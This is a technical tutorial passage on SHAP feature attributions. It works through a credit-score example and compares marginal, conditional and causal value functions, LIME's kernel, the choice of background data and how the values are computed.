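| 20A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20AB | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 40 | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Readers can't tell from the bottom row alone that there was an interaction. The score 10 + 35A + 25B has no interaction, but it has the same average, gives this applicant the same 70 points and has the same SHAP values. But if the applicant's debt became high, this score would fall to 45 and the lender's score to 40. Neither drop equals debt's SHAP value of 12.5.

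### SHAP's three properties

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values from a different set of properties. Local accuracy, which is another name for efficiency, requires φ₀ and the attributions to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires an attribution of 0 for anything absent from the original input, such as a word that is not in the text. It has no effect on a table where every applicant has a value for every feature. Missingness differs from the dummy axiom because the salary account is in the applicant's record, so missingness alone would allow it any attribution.

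The most important property is consistency, which concerns two models given the same input. If a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, its attribution must not be lower in the second.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. For example, one rule shrinks the one-at-a-time losses of 20 and 15 in proportion until they add up to 30, which gives 17.1 for income and 12.9 for debt. Suppose the lender then raises the reward for low debt from 10 points to 20. Income still adds the same amount to every coalition, so consistency, applied in both directions, requires its attribution to stay the same. The shrinking rule raises it to 17.8, while its Shapley value stays at 17.5.

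Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, calls consistency "strong monotonicity" and proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. Someone who sees no reason to require linearity can therefore rely on consistency instead.

Lundberg and Lee go further and claim that symmetry is redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) disprove this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* with a rule that credits the features in one fixed order. If income always comes first, income gets 15 points, debt gets 15 and the salary account gets 0, which add up to 30. Each amount is what the feature adds to one particular coalition, so it can't fall if the feature's contributions to all coalitions rise. The rule therefore has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, but it does not give the Shapley values.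 It also splits the bonus unequally, giving income 5 points and debt 10, although the two contribute equally to it.

Van Batenburg also gives a counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored. The mistake doesn't change any SHAP values, which are already symmetric, but it means that a user must also accept symmetry for the theorem to apply. For a fixed v, SHAP values are the only additive attributions that always satisfy local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry.

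### Linear models

In a linear model f = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ, the order of arrival makes no difference. When feature j joins a coalition, the average E[xⱼ] in the calculation of v gives way to the actual value xⱼ, and v changes by the same amount whichever features are already present. The average over orders is therefore that amount, which confirms the rule given earlier for linear models:

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), with φ₀ = β₀ + Σ βⱼE[xⱼ]

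Aas and colleagues prove this for independent features. With the value function used here, it also holds when the features are correlated, because values for the absent features are drawn independently of the present ones.

Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the right formula for φⱼ but uses only the model's intercept, b, as the constant. Without the bonus, the credit score would be 20 + 20A + 10B, and the applicant would score 50. Income would get 20(1 − ½) = 10 and debt 10(1 − ½) = 5. The correct constant is 20 + 10 + 5 = 35, which gives a total of 35 + 10 + 5 = 50. With the intercept of 20 as the constant, the total would be 35 instead of 50, which violates local accuracy.

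A SHAP value also differs from a slope, because the formula gives 0 to a feature whose value is exactly average, even if the model is extremely sensitive to that feature.

### The same numbers from a regression

LIME finds its weights by regression, and the Shapley values are the solution of a regression too. Fit φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ to v(z) by weighted least squares, where z runs over all 2^M coalitions and zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present. If |z| is the number of present features and C(M, |z|) is the number of coalitions of that size, the weights are

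k(z) = (M − 1) / (C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|))

This is the Shapley kernel. Some papers, including *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025), write it as 1/C(M − 2, |z| − 1). This is M times as large for every coalition, so the fit is the same.

For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is 0 and the weight is infinite. Any error on these two coalitions would make the loss infinite, so the fit must satisfy two constraints exactly: φ₀ = v(∅), and φ₀ plus all the attributions equals the prediction. A program can use these constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting the rest, or it can replace infinity with a large number. Aas and colleagues suggest a million. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) includes a proof that a very large weight leads to the Shapley values.

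The credit score example is small enough to solve this way by hand. The constant must be 40, and the attributions a, b and c of the three features must add up to 30. The six remaining coalitions each have a weight of ⅓. For coalition A, v is 15 above the constant, so the error is 15 − a. For coalition BC, v is 10 above the constant, so the error is 10 − (b + c), which equals a − 20 because b + c = 30 − a. The sum of these two squared errors is smallest when a is halfway between 15 and 20, at 17.5. In the same way, coalitions B and AC give b = 12.5, and coalitions C and AB give c = 0. The three attributions add up to 30, as required. Income contributes 15 when it is added first and 20 when it is added last, so the regression is averaging the same contributions as before.

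For the general case, *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) outlines a short proof. The Shapley values and the regression solution both depend linearly on v, so if they agree on every value function that is 1 for a single coalition and 0 for all others, they agree on every v. While preparing their SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

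### How LIME's regression differs

LIME's kernel, exp(−D²/σ²), gives a coalition less weight the more features are absent. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a coalition with one feature present gets the same weight as one with one feature absent, and it has no width to choose. The table lists the weights from both kernels for ten features, with D² as the number of absent features and LIME's width σ at the package's default for ten columns, about 2.4.

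| Features present | Shapley kernel | LIME's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.17 |

The Shapley kernel is not local in LIME's sense. With ten features, it gives a coalition with one feature present 70 times the weight of a coalition with five, even though the coalition of five is closer to the original input.

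LIME gives the original input the largest weight, but this weight is finite, so the fit can have an error there if that reduces errors elsewhere. LIME's constant and feature weights therefore need not add up to the prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a weighted fit of this kind guarantees efficiency only if the empty and full coalitions have infinite weight. LIME's limit on the number of features can move the sum further from the prediction, as it did when the explanation could contain only income. The regression for Shapley values has no such limit and no penalty on the size of the coefficients.

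To see the effect of the kernel alone, one can fit LIME's regression to the same v that SHAP uses. The shortcut from the previous section, with a joint bonus of 5 instead of 20, gives these results:

| Kernel | Constant | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Total for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 40 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 70 |
| LIME, very wide | 38.75 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 68.75 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 13.7 | 69.6 |
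| LIME, σ towards 0 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 70 |

The very wide kernel weights all coalitions equally. It gives the Shapley attributions here, but its constant is too low, so the constant and attributions don't add up to the prediction. The attributions match only because the example has no interaction of more than two features. If the model added a bonus only when three particular features were all present, equal weights would give each feature a quarter of the bonus, while the Shapley value would give each a third. With the very narrow kernel, the constant and attributions do add up to the prediction, but the constant is no longer the average score and the attributions are again the one-at-a-time losses.

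These differences are small compared with the effect of changing what an "absent" feature means. With the same kernel (σ = 1), LIME gave income a weight of 34.6 in the previous section, compared with 18.7 in the table above. The earlier weight was larger because an "absent" income meant not having a steady income, whereas here it means the income status of a random applicant. When LIME and SHAP disagree about a prediction, the kernel may therefore not be the main reason.

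Aas and colleagues describe the contrast differently, saying that SHAP explains the gap between a prediction and the average for everyone, while LIME explains the gap between the prediction and the average for similar people. This conveys that LIME is local, but it isn't literally true of LIME's weights. At σ = 1 in the example above, the weighted average of v is 61, which is 9 below the prediction, while LIME's weights add up to 32. That sum is how much the surrogate's own prediction changes when every feature goes from absent to present.

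### Comparing SHAP with people's answers

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP divides credit as people would. They described two simple models to participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the second, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and as a group earned one dollar for each question the top scorer got right. Fifty-two people divided the 5 dollars among the men.

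If an absent symptom means the patient does not have it, a fever adds 5 points when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1, and so is the cough's. For the three men, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each group with the output of the explanation methods, which included LIME and DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that compares an input with a reference input. They found much stronger agreement with SHAP than with the other methods.

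The result supports the claim that Shapley values match a common intuition about sharing credit. The match is fairly impressive in the story of the three men, because someone could just as well give the best man all 5 dollars as split them 3, 2 and 0. The sickness score is a weaker test, because anyone who treats the symptoms alike and divides both points between them must answer 1 and 1.

However, the task favoured SHAP, because Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide up a total, which SHAP does and LIME does not. With absent symptoms set to 0 and σ = 1, the regression from the previous section would give each symptom a weight of about −0.9. These weights make no sense as a division of 2 points, but they reflect that removing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5. A participant asked what would happen if the cough went away might have found the negative weight more helpful.

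The participants also knew exactly how each model worked, and "absent" had an obvious meaning in both stories. The study therefore can't show whether SHAP values help people understand a model they don't already know, or whether people would agree with any particular choice of background data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values don't naturally suit what people want from explanations.

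### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

The theorem takes v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi list several published methods that all use the Shapley value but define v differently. Some retrain the model without the absent features, some average over data, and some replace absent features with fixed values. Users of any of these methods can cite the same theorem, although the methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. In their preprint, Sundararajan and Najmi say that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". The abstract of the published version of *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* uses the milder word "inapplicable", which seems fairer because the theorem is still a good reason to prefer one division of a given v over another.

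The axioms also apply to v, not to the model. The dummy axiom gives 0 to a feature that never changes v, but a feature that never changes f can still change v. If the values drawn for absent features depended on the present ones, the salary account would change v and receive a share of the 30 points without violating any axiom.

Sundararajan and Najmi try to close this gap with axioms about f itself. They show that the Shapley value with a single fixed replacement for each absent feature is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms. One of these is that if f never decreases as a feature increases, the feature's attribution must not decrease either. Replacing this axiom with one about models that depend only on the sum of their features makes integrated gradients the only such method instead. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³, with an input of 5 and 1 and a replacement value of 0 for both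 features, the Shapley value divides the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36.

A user who settles on the Shapley value with fixed replacements still has to choose the replacements. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has neither a steady income nor low debt, instead of with the average applicant. Then v(∅) = 20, v(A) = 40, v(B) = 30 and v(AB) = 70. Income gets 30 points and debt gets 20, up from 17.5 and 12.5. The theorem guarantees that each pair of numbers is the right division of its v, but it doesn't determine which v the lender should use.

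## Choosing what it means for a feature to be absent

There are two common rules for filling in absent features, and they can give very different explanations of the same prediction.

Write x_S for the applicant's own values of the features in S, and X_rest for the other features of someone drawn at random from the background data, which for now are all the lender's applicants. The SHAP values of 17.5 for income and 12.5 for debt came from the marginal value function,

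v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where E is the average over all such draws. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

which is the average prediction for people who really have the values x_S.

Suppose only the salary account (C) is present. For the marginal value, the lender writes "has a salary account" into every applicant's record, and the average score stays at 40. For the conditional value, the lender averages the scores of only the applicants who have a salary account. They all have a steady income, so the average is 55.

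Many papers call the marginal value function "interventional" and the conditional one "observational".

### The independence assumption

If the features are independent, the two rules agree, because the people who share the values x_S have the same mix of other features as everyone else. Steady income and low debt are independent in the lender's data, so if the explanation covers only those two features, both rules give them 17.5 and 12.5 points.

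Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional value function. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they assumed that the features were independent, which makes the conditional average equal to the marginal one. They also offered a cruder shortcut that assumes a linear model as well and sets each absent feature to its average, so the model runs only once per coalition. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose program based on the Shapley regression, assumes independence, so its output does not match the 2017 definition when features are dependent.

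LIME's default sampling for tables also breaks the links between columns, because it draws each column separately. Kernel SHAP takes all the absent values from one background row at a time, so it breaks only the links between present and absent features.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The two value functions differ for the credit score only when the salary account is present and steady income is absent:

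| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| A | 55 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 55 |
| A and B | 70 | 70 |
| A and C | 55 | 55 |
| B and C | 50 | 70 |
| All three | 70 | 70 |

Under the conditional rule, income adds nothing once the salary account is present. Its SHAP value is

φ_A = ⅓·15 + ⅙·20 + ⅙·0 + ⅓·0 = 8.33

where the terms are for joining nobody, B, C, and both B and C. The salary account gets the same amount, because it carries the same information. Debt adds 10 points if it arrives first and 15 otherwise, so it gets ⅓·10 + ⅔·15 = 13.33.

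| Value function | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Salary account (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 8.33 | 13.33 | 8.33 |

Debt's value has risen by 0.83 points, although debt is unrelated to the salary account. Because two features now reveal the applicant's income, debt is more likely to be added after the income is known, when it contributes more. A third copy of the income information would raise debt's value to 13.75 points and leave the three copies with 5.42 each. The conditional values therefore depend on which features are included, even if the model ignores some of them.

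Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then added body mass index to the features to be explained, but not to the model. Body mass index had marginal values of zero, but its conditional values were nonzero, and the importance of the other features fell.

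This can be useful, for example, when a lender removes a sensitive attribute from its model. A large conditional value for that attribute suggests that other features are acting as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues note that a simpler analysis of correlations can also reveal such proxies.

In a linear model, a formula from Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows how much credit moves. For two features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional value of feature 1 is

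φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The first term is the marginal value. The formula also requires the average of each feature to change linearly with the other, as it does for normally distributed features. If the model is 10x₂, the correlation is 0.8 and both features equal 1, then x₁ gets 4 of the 10 points. If x₁ is −1 instead, it gets −4 and x₂ gets 14, because a person with such a low x₁ would usually have a low x₂ too.

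### Grouping dependent features

The lender can avoid dividing credit between income and the salary account by treating them as one player. Then v is 55 with the pair alone, 50 with debt alone and 70 with both. The pair gets 17.5 and debt gets 12.5 under either value function, because the pair is independent of debt.

Adding up the separate conditional values afterwards gives a different result. The pair gets 8.33 + 8.33 = 16.67, because debt keeps the 0.83 points it gained from the duplicate. Aas and colleagues use such sums. They cluster the features by the absolute rank correlation between each pair, and do this once for the whole dataset so that different people's explanations have the same groups. Summing by group makes a long list easier to read and can reveal a group that matters even though none of its members ranks highly. But the amounts can differ from those the groups would get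 as single players.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) treats groups of features as single players. In its study of 845 people with colorectal cancer, all of a patient's gene measurements form one player. This reduces computation, because the number of coalitions depends on the number of groups instead of the number of genes.

For the credit applicant, grouping seems the clearest way to explain why the score is 70. It doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether the model uses the salary account.

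### Different models with the same predictions

Suppose another lender's formula reads the salary account instead of income:

20 + 20C + 10B + 20BC

It gives every real applicant the same score as before, because C always equals A. But the marginal values of income and the salary account swap places:

| Formula reads | Marginal values of A, B, C | Conditional values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 17.5, 12.5, 0 | 8.33, 13.33, 8.33 |
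| Salary account | 0, 12.5, 17.5 | 8.33, 13.33, 8.33 |
| The average of both formulas | 8.75, 12.5, 8.75 | 8.33, 13.33, 8.33 |

Which column is better depends on what the reader wants to learn. The marginal values correctly show which feature the formula uses. The conditional values depend only on predictions for people who can exist, so they are the same for both formulas. If training could just as easily have produced either formula, a reader interested in applicants may not care which one the lender got.

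Marginal values can distinguish between the formulas only by using scores for people who never occur, such as someone with a steady income and no salary account. The training data doesn't determine those scores. Suppose the original model adds 40 points for such people. No real applicant's score changes, but the marginal values become 27.5 for income, 12.5 for debt and −10 for the salary account. A reader would conclude that having a salary account lowered the applicant's score by 10 points, although it has never lowered any real applicant's score.

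Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, studied this problem with a loan model that had two features, age and life stage (young, middle or older). Each age belongs to exactly one life stage. For every possible applicant, the prediction depended only on whether they were over 50. For impossible combinations, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" stage, the model added an arbitrary amount. Kernel SHAP evaluated impossible combinations in 31.8% of coalitions, and as the arbitrary amount grew, it increasingly ranked life stage above age. Using an estimated conditional distribution reduced that share to 4.8%, and a method that keeps inputs close to the observed data reduced it to 5.1%. Both still ranked life stage first for a substantial fraction of applicants.

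Lee and colleagues' method, RelShap, finds rules such as "age determines life stage" in the database and fills in the absent features accordingly. It evaluated no impossible combinations and always ranked age first. The method relies on the rules being true, but in a small dataset a coincidence can look like a rule. It can also credit features the model doesn't use. In the lender's data, income determines the salary account and the salary account determines income, so enforcing both rules gives exactly the conditional values, including 8.33 points for the account.

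### The case for marginal values

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that SHAP's approximation was right and its definition was wrong. The paper distinguishes between a person's actual features and the values entered into the model. An applicant's actual income is connected to many other facts about the applicant, but the number in the income field can be changed without changing the other fields.

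To find out what an input does to the output, they say, one should set it and see what happens. Causal researchers write this as do(X_S = x_S), as opposed to merely observing that X_S equals x_S. Setting some inputs doesn't affect how the others are distributed, so

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

which is the marginal value function. The argument requires no theory of how income and salary accounts are related in the world. The only causal fact it uses is that a program's inputs cause its output.

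Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional values on linear models, taking each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average as the correct attribution. The marginal values were closer to it, both in simulations and on smartphone sensor data. But for a linear model this attribution is the marginal SHAP value, so the comparison was almost bound to favor marginal values. It does show how far conditional values can move from the coefficients, but the case for marginal values has to rest on the causal argument.

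That argument seems right about programs. If an auditor asks whether the lender's software uses the salary account, 8.33 is a misleading answer. But the argument assumes that the user wants to know how the program responds to its inputs, including inputs that could never come from a real person.

### The case for conditional values

Aas and colleagues instead want v(S) to be as close as possible to the prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional average is the best guess because no other guess has a smaller expected squared error. Someone who knows only that an applicant has a salary account should expect a score of 55, and the marginal value of 40 leaves out what the account reveals about income.

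They tested the independence assumption in simulations, taking the conditional values as the truth. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did worse than all the alternatives once the correlations were above 0.05. A harder test used a model made of decision trees and ten features with skewed distributions, similar to those in a real mortgage dataset. Kernel SHAP's average error per SHAP value was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best alternative. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, was supposed to account for some of the dependence, but its error was nearly the same as Kernel SHAP's, at 1.181.

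These errors, like those of Janzing and colleagues, are distances from the team's own preferred answer, so neither set of simulations can show which definition is better. The results do show that marginal values approximate conditional values poorly, even when the correlations are modest.

The disagreement can also be large in practice. Aas and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP with their conditional method on a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The two methods mostly agreed on features that were nearly independent of the rest. For one customer, however, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

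### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that both kinds of value are useful, but for different questions. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and they tested each on a task that seemed to suit it.

For the credit task, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal SHAP values.

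For this model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature moves to its average, so no other ranking could do better on this measure. The test also changes one field at a time, which an applicant usually can't do. The result therefore illustrates well what marginal values are for, but gives little evidence that they help people get loans.

The biological task used real measurements of gene activity from people with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those genes and adding noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by the average size of their conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values did. Conditional values gave some credit to dropped genes that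 were correlated with the ones the Lasso kept.

Marginal values for an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, recovered about as many of the true genes as the conditional values did. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. If the aim is to spread credit among related features, it may be better to train a model that does so than to change the explanation.

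Chen and colleagues' distinction is a sensible guide, but "true to the data" is easy to misread. A gene can have a large conditional value because it is correlated with another gene that affects the outcome. Neither the conditional rule nor the marginal rule can show whether the first gene itself affects the outcome.

### Using causes in the world

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept the idea of setting features instead of observing them, but they apply it to the world and not just to the input fields. If a feature changes, the features it causes change too. Their value function is

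v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

This looks like the formula of Janzing and colleagues, but here do(X_S = x_S) means, for instance, changing the applicant's actual income and letting the consequences follow.

They use the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature. Suppose the model uses only the temperature and adds 10 rentals per degree. The yearly average is 10°C, the winter average is 4°C, and today is a winter day at 13°C. The marginal values are +30 for temperature and 0 for the season. But 13°C is very warm for winter, and the season normally affects rentals by changing the temperature. The causal values, averaged over both orders of adding the features, are −30 for the season and +60 for temperature. The season's −30 is an indirect effect, because the model doesn't use the season.

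The account's share of the credit depends on what causes what. If income leads to a salary account, giving someone an account doesn't change their income, so the account gets 0. It also gets 0 if a third factor, such as a job, causes both. If the account led to the income, it would share the credit. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities, since C equals A in all of them, so the user has to know from another source which one is true.

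Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, another way to use causal knowledge. These values keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If income causes the salary account, the allowed orders are A–C–B, A–B–C and B–A–C. Income gets 15, 15 and 20 points in these orders, an average of 16.67. The account always comes after income and adds nothing.

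| Assumption | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Salary account (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, A causes C | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Causal, C causes A | 8.33 | 13.33 | 8.33 |
| Asymmetric, A before C | 16.67 | 13.33 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, C before A | 0 | 13.33 | 16.67 |

Asymmetric values need less causal information than causal values. They need only a partial ordering of the features, whereas causal values also require the user to say whether related features with no known order influence each other or share a hidden cause. Both need estimates of how features depend on each other. Van de Wiel and colleagues use asymmetric values for cancer because genes act partly through the stage of the disease, and they want the genes to receive credit for this indirect effect. They reject a marginal version because it makes little sense to account for the direction of a relationship but ignore the relationship itself.

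The drawback is the loss of symmetry. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes/no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. If the user declares that feature 1 comes before feature 2, the features' asymmetric values become 0 and ½, even if the declared causal link has zero strength.

Rozenfeld uses these methods to argue against conditional values. Averaging the two asymmetric rows in the table gives the conditional values, 8.33, 13.33 and 8.33. He concludes that the conditional approach is unsound because it treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, whereas the problems with marginal values, such as sparse data and poor extrapolation, are practical.

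The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if readers interpret the numbers causally. The conditional value function can also describe what someone should expect after learning a fact, even if the fact causes nothing. Still, many people read "contributed 8.33 points" as a causal claim, so the warning is worth taking seriously.

### Estimating conditional values

With three yes/no features, the lender can easily compute conditional averages by finding the applicants with matching values and averaging their scores. With many features, or with exact amounts such as an income of 45,273, there may be no matching applicants. The user must then estimate the values of the absent features.

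Aas and colleagues tried several ways of drawing plausible values and feeding them to the model:

- The Gaussian method assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. If two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, and the present one is 1, the method draws the absent one from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6.
- The copula method first converts each column to a normal distribution by its ranks, draws values in the same way and converts them back. It can handle skewed columns, but still assumes a simple form of dependence.
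- The empirical method takes the absent values from training rows that resemble the applicant in the present features, giving closer rows more weight. A bandwidth sets how quickly the weight falls. If it is very large, every row counts equally and the result is the marginal value. If it is very small, the estimate depends on a handful of rows.

The empirical method works best when few features are present, because close matches become rare as more features have to match. Aas and colleagues therefore combined the methods, using the empirical one for up to three present features and a Gaussian or copula for more. In their ten-feature test, the average errors were:

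| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Marginal (Kernel SHAP) | 1.182 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical with copula | 0.236 |
| Empirical with Gaussian | 0.199 |

With a fixed bandwidth, the combined method takes about as long as ordinary Kernel SHAP. Choosing the bandwidth from the data is much slower. Categorical features are also a problem, because a normal distribution might fill in a fractional value, such as 0.7 of a salary account.

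Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, review two further approaches. Generative models, such as a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns to produce realistic data), can draw values for the absent features without assuming a particular distribution. Regression fits a second model that predicts f(x) from the present features alone, so no values need to be drawn. When the second model is trained to minimize squared error, the best possible prediction is the conditional average of f(x) given the present features.

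Regression can use a separate model for each coalition. This is usually more accurate, but ten features require 1,022 models (the empty and full coalitions don't need one). Alternatively, one model can cover all coalitions if it is trained on rows with some features masked.

Olsen and Christensen tried to make separate regressions cheaper with TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new table as input and makes predictions without further training. Since the true SHAP values were unknown for their five real datasets, they measured the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the estimate of v(S). Lower is better, but the gap can't reach zero, because a few features rarely determine a prediction. Three of the datasets show the range of results:

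| Dataset | Marginal | Best method without TabPFN | Best TabPFN version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 8 features | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 features | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

On the abalone data, where the shellfish measurements are highly correlated, ignoring the dependence between features gave very poor results. TabPFN took about four minutes, compared with nearly twelve hours for the best earlier method, but only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor.

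On the wine data, TabPFN's error was nearly twice that of the best method and not far below that of the marginal method, although the paper's summary describes TabPFN as only slightly worse where it doesn't win. The wine model was a random forest, whose predictions jump instead of changing smoothly. Olsen and Christensen recommend estimating v(S) with a model similar to the one being explained, which here means another forest, and that took over nine hours.

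Even with TabPFN, explanations are slow when there are many coalitions. On a dataset of US adults with 14 features, and therefore 16,384 coalitions, the default version took about three days to explain 162 predictions, compared with 35 days for a tree-based alternative. Running the network once per estimate instead of averaging eight runs cut the default version's time to about 11 hours with almost no loss of accuracy.

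### Whom to compare the applicant with

The user has to choose the background data as well as the value function, which determines how to draw absent features from that data. Suppose the lender compares the applicant only with people who have low debt. Their average score is 50, so there are now 20 points to explain. Steady income raises the average from 50 to 70, and low debt changes nothing, since everyone in the group has it. Under the marginal rule, income gets 20 points and debt gets 0.

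| Background data | Average score | Income (A) | Debt (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Low debt only | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| High debt only | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Steady income only | 55 | 0 | 15 |

The applicant, the formula and the score are the same in every row, and the salary account always gets 0. A value of 0 for debt means that debt doesn't distinguish this applicant from the comparison group, not that the model ignores debt. With the low-debt group under the conditional rule, income and the salary account get 10 points each, and debt still gets 0.

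The background can also change by accident. If 80% of the background rows had low debt, instead of 50%, and income were still independent of debt, the average would be 46. Income would get 19 points and debt only 5. This could easily happen if the lender used a training set that it had rebalanced to include more people who defaulted, and forgot that the set no longer resembled its applicants.

More generally, a common value gets less credit than a rare one. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2. If both equal 2, but 90% of people have a 2 for the first feature and 50% for the second, the first gets a credit of 0.1 and the second 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi had presented this as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the features identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that an explanation of how a prediction differs from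 the average should give unequal credit here, which seems right. Someone who wants equal credit can instead compare the prediction with the one for a single fixed person who has a 1 for both features.

Heskes and colleagues connect the choice to psychological research on what people regard as normal. When people ask why something happened, they usually have a more normal alternative in mind. A refused applicant may want a comparison with people who got the loan, while a model developer may want one with the whole population. The mathematics doesn't determine which group to use, so the user should pick it before seeing the values. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the group that gives the most convenient explanation.

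### A procedure for choosing

1. Write the question as a comparison, such as "Why did this applicant score 70 when the average applicant scores 40?", and use the people on the other side of it as the background data. Check that the background has the same mix of people as the group it is supposed to represent.

2. Look for dependence among the features, including cases where one feature determines another. If there is almost none, use marginal values, which are cheaper and nearly the same as conditional ones. If some features are versions of the same fact and the reader doesn't need to separate them, make them one player.

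3. Use marginal values if the question is what the program does with its inputs, as when an auditor wants to know whether it reads a forbidden field. Run the model on some of the unrealistic inputs that the calculation creates. If the outputs are strange, enforce the known rules of the data or retrain the model with fewer redundant features, and see whether the explanation changes.

4. Use conditional values if the question is what the features reveal about the prediction, for example when someone will see only part of a record or is looking for stand-ins for an excluded attribute. Leave out features that are irrelevant to the question, since every extra copy takes credit from the others. Compare at least two estimators, one of them similar to the model being explained.

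5. Use causal values if the question is how a change in a person's circumstances would affect the prediction, and state the assumed causes. If only the order of causes and effects is known, asymmetric values are an option, but try the other plausible orders as well. If nobody can defend any causal assumption, don't give a causal answer.

6. Report the value function, the background data and any groups alongside the numbers. "Income contributed 17.5 points" is incomplete. "Compared with all applicants, and filling in absent features without regard to the present ones, income contributed 17.5 points" is clumsy, but another person can check it.

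## Computing SHAP values in practice

An exact calculation of SHAP values needs v for every coalition, and under the marginal rule each v is an average over the background data. With M features and R background rows, this takes about 2^M × R calls to the model. The credit score has 8 coalitions, and four rows are enough to represent the lender's applicants, so 32 calls are enough. With 100 background rows, the cost grows quickly:

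| Features | Coalitions | Model calls | Time at 1,000 calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 1.7 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 3.4 years |

A program can evaluate only a sample of the coalitions, which reduces computation but introduces some error. For certain kinds of model, such as decision trees, it can also use the model's structure to compute exact SHAP values without going through the coalitions one by one.

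### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value directly:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Draw a background row at random and run the model on it.
3. Replace the row's values with the applicant's, one feature at a time in that order, running the model after each replacement.
4. Credit each feature with the change in the output when its value went in.
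5. Repeat many times and average the credits.

The credits from each pass add up to the applicant's prediction minus the background row's prediction, because each step starts where the previous one ended. With 30 features, 1,000 passes take about 30,000 model calls.

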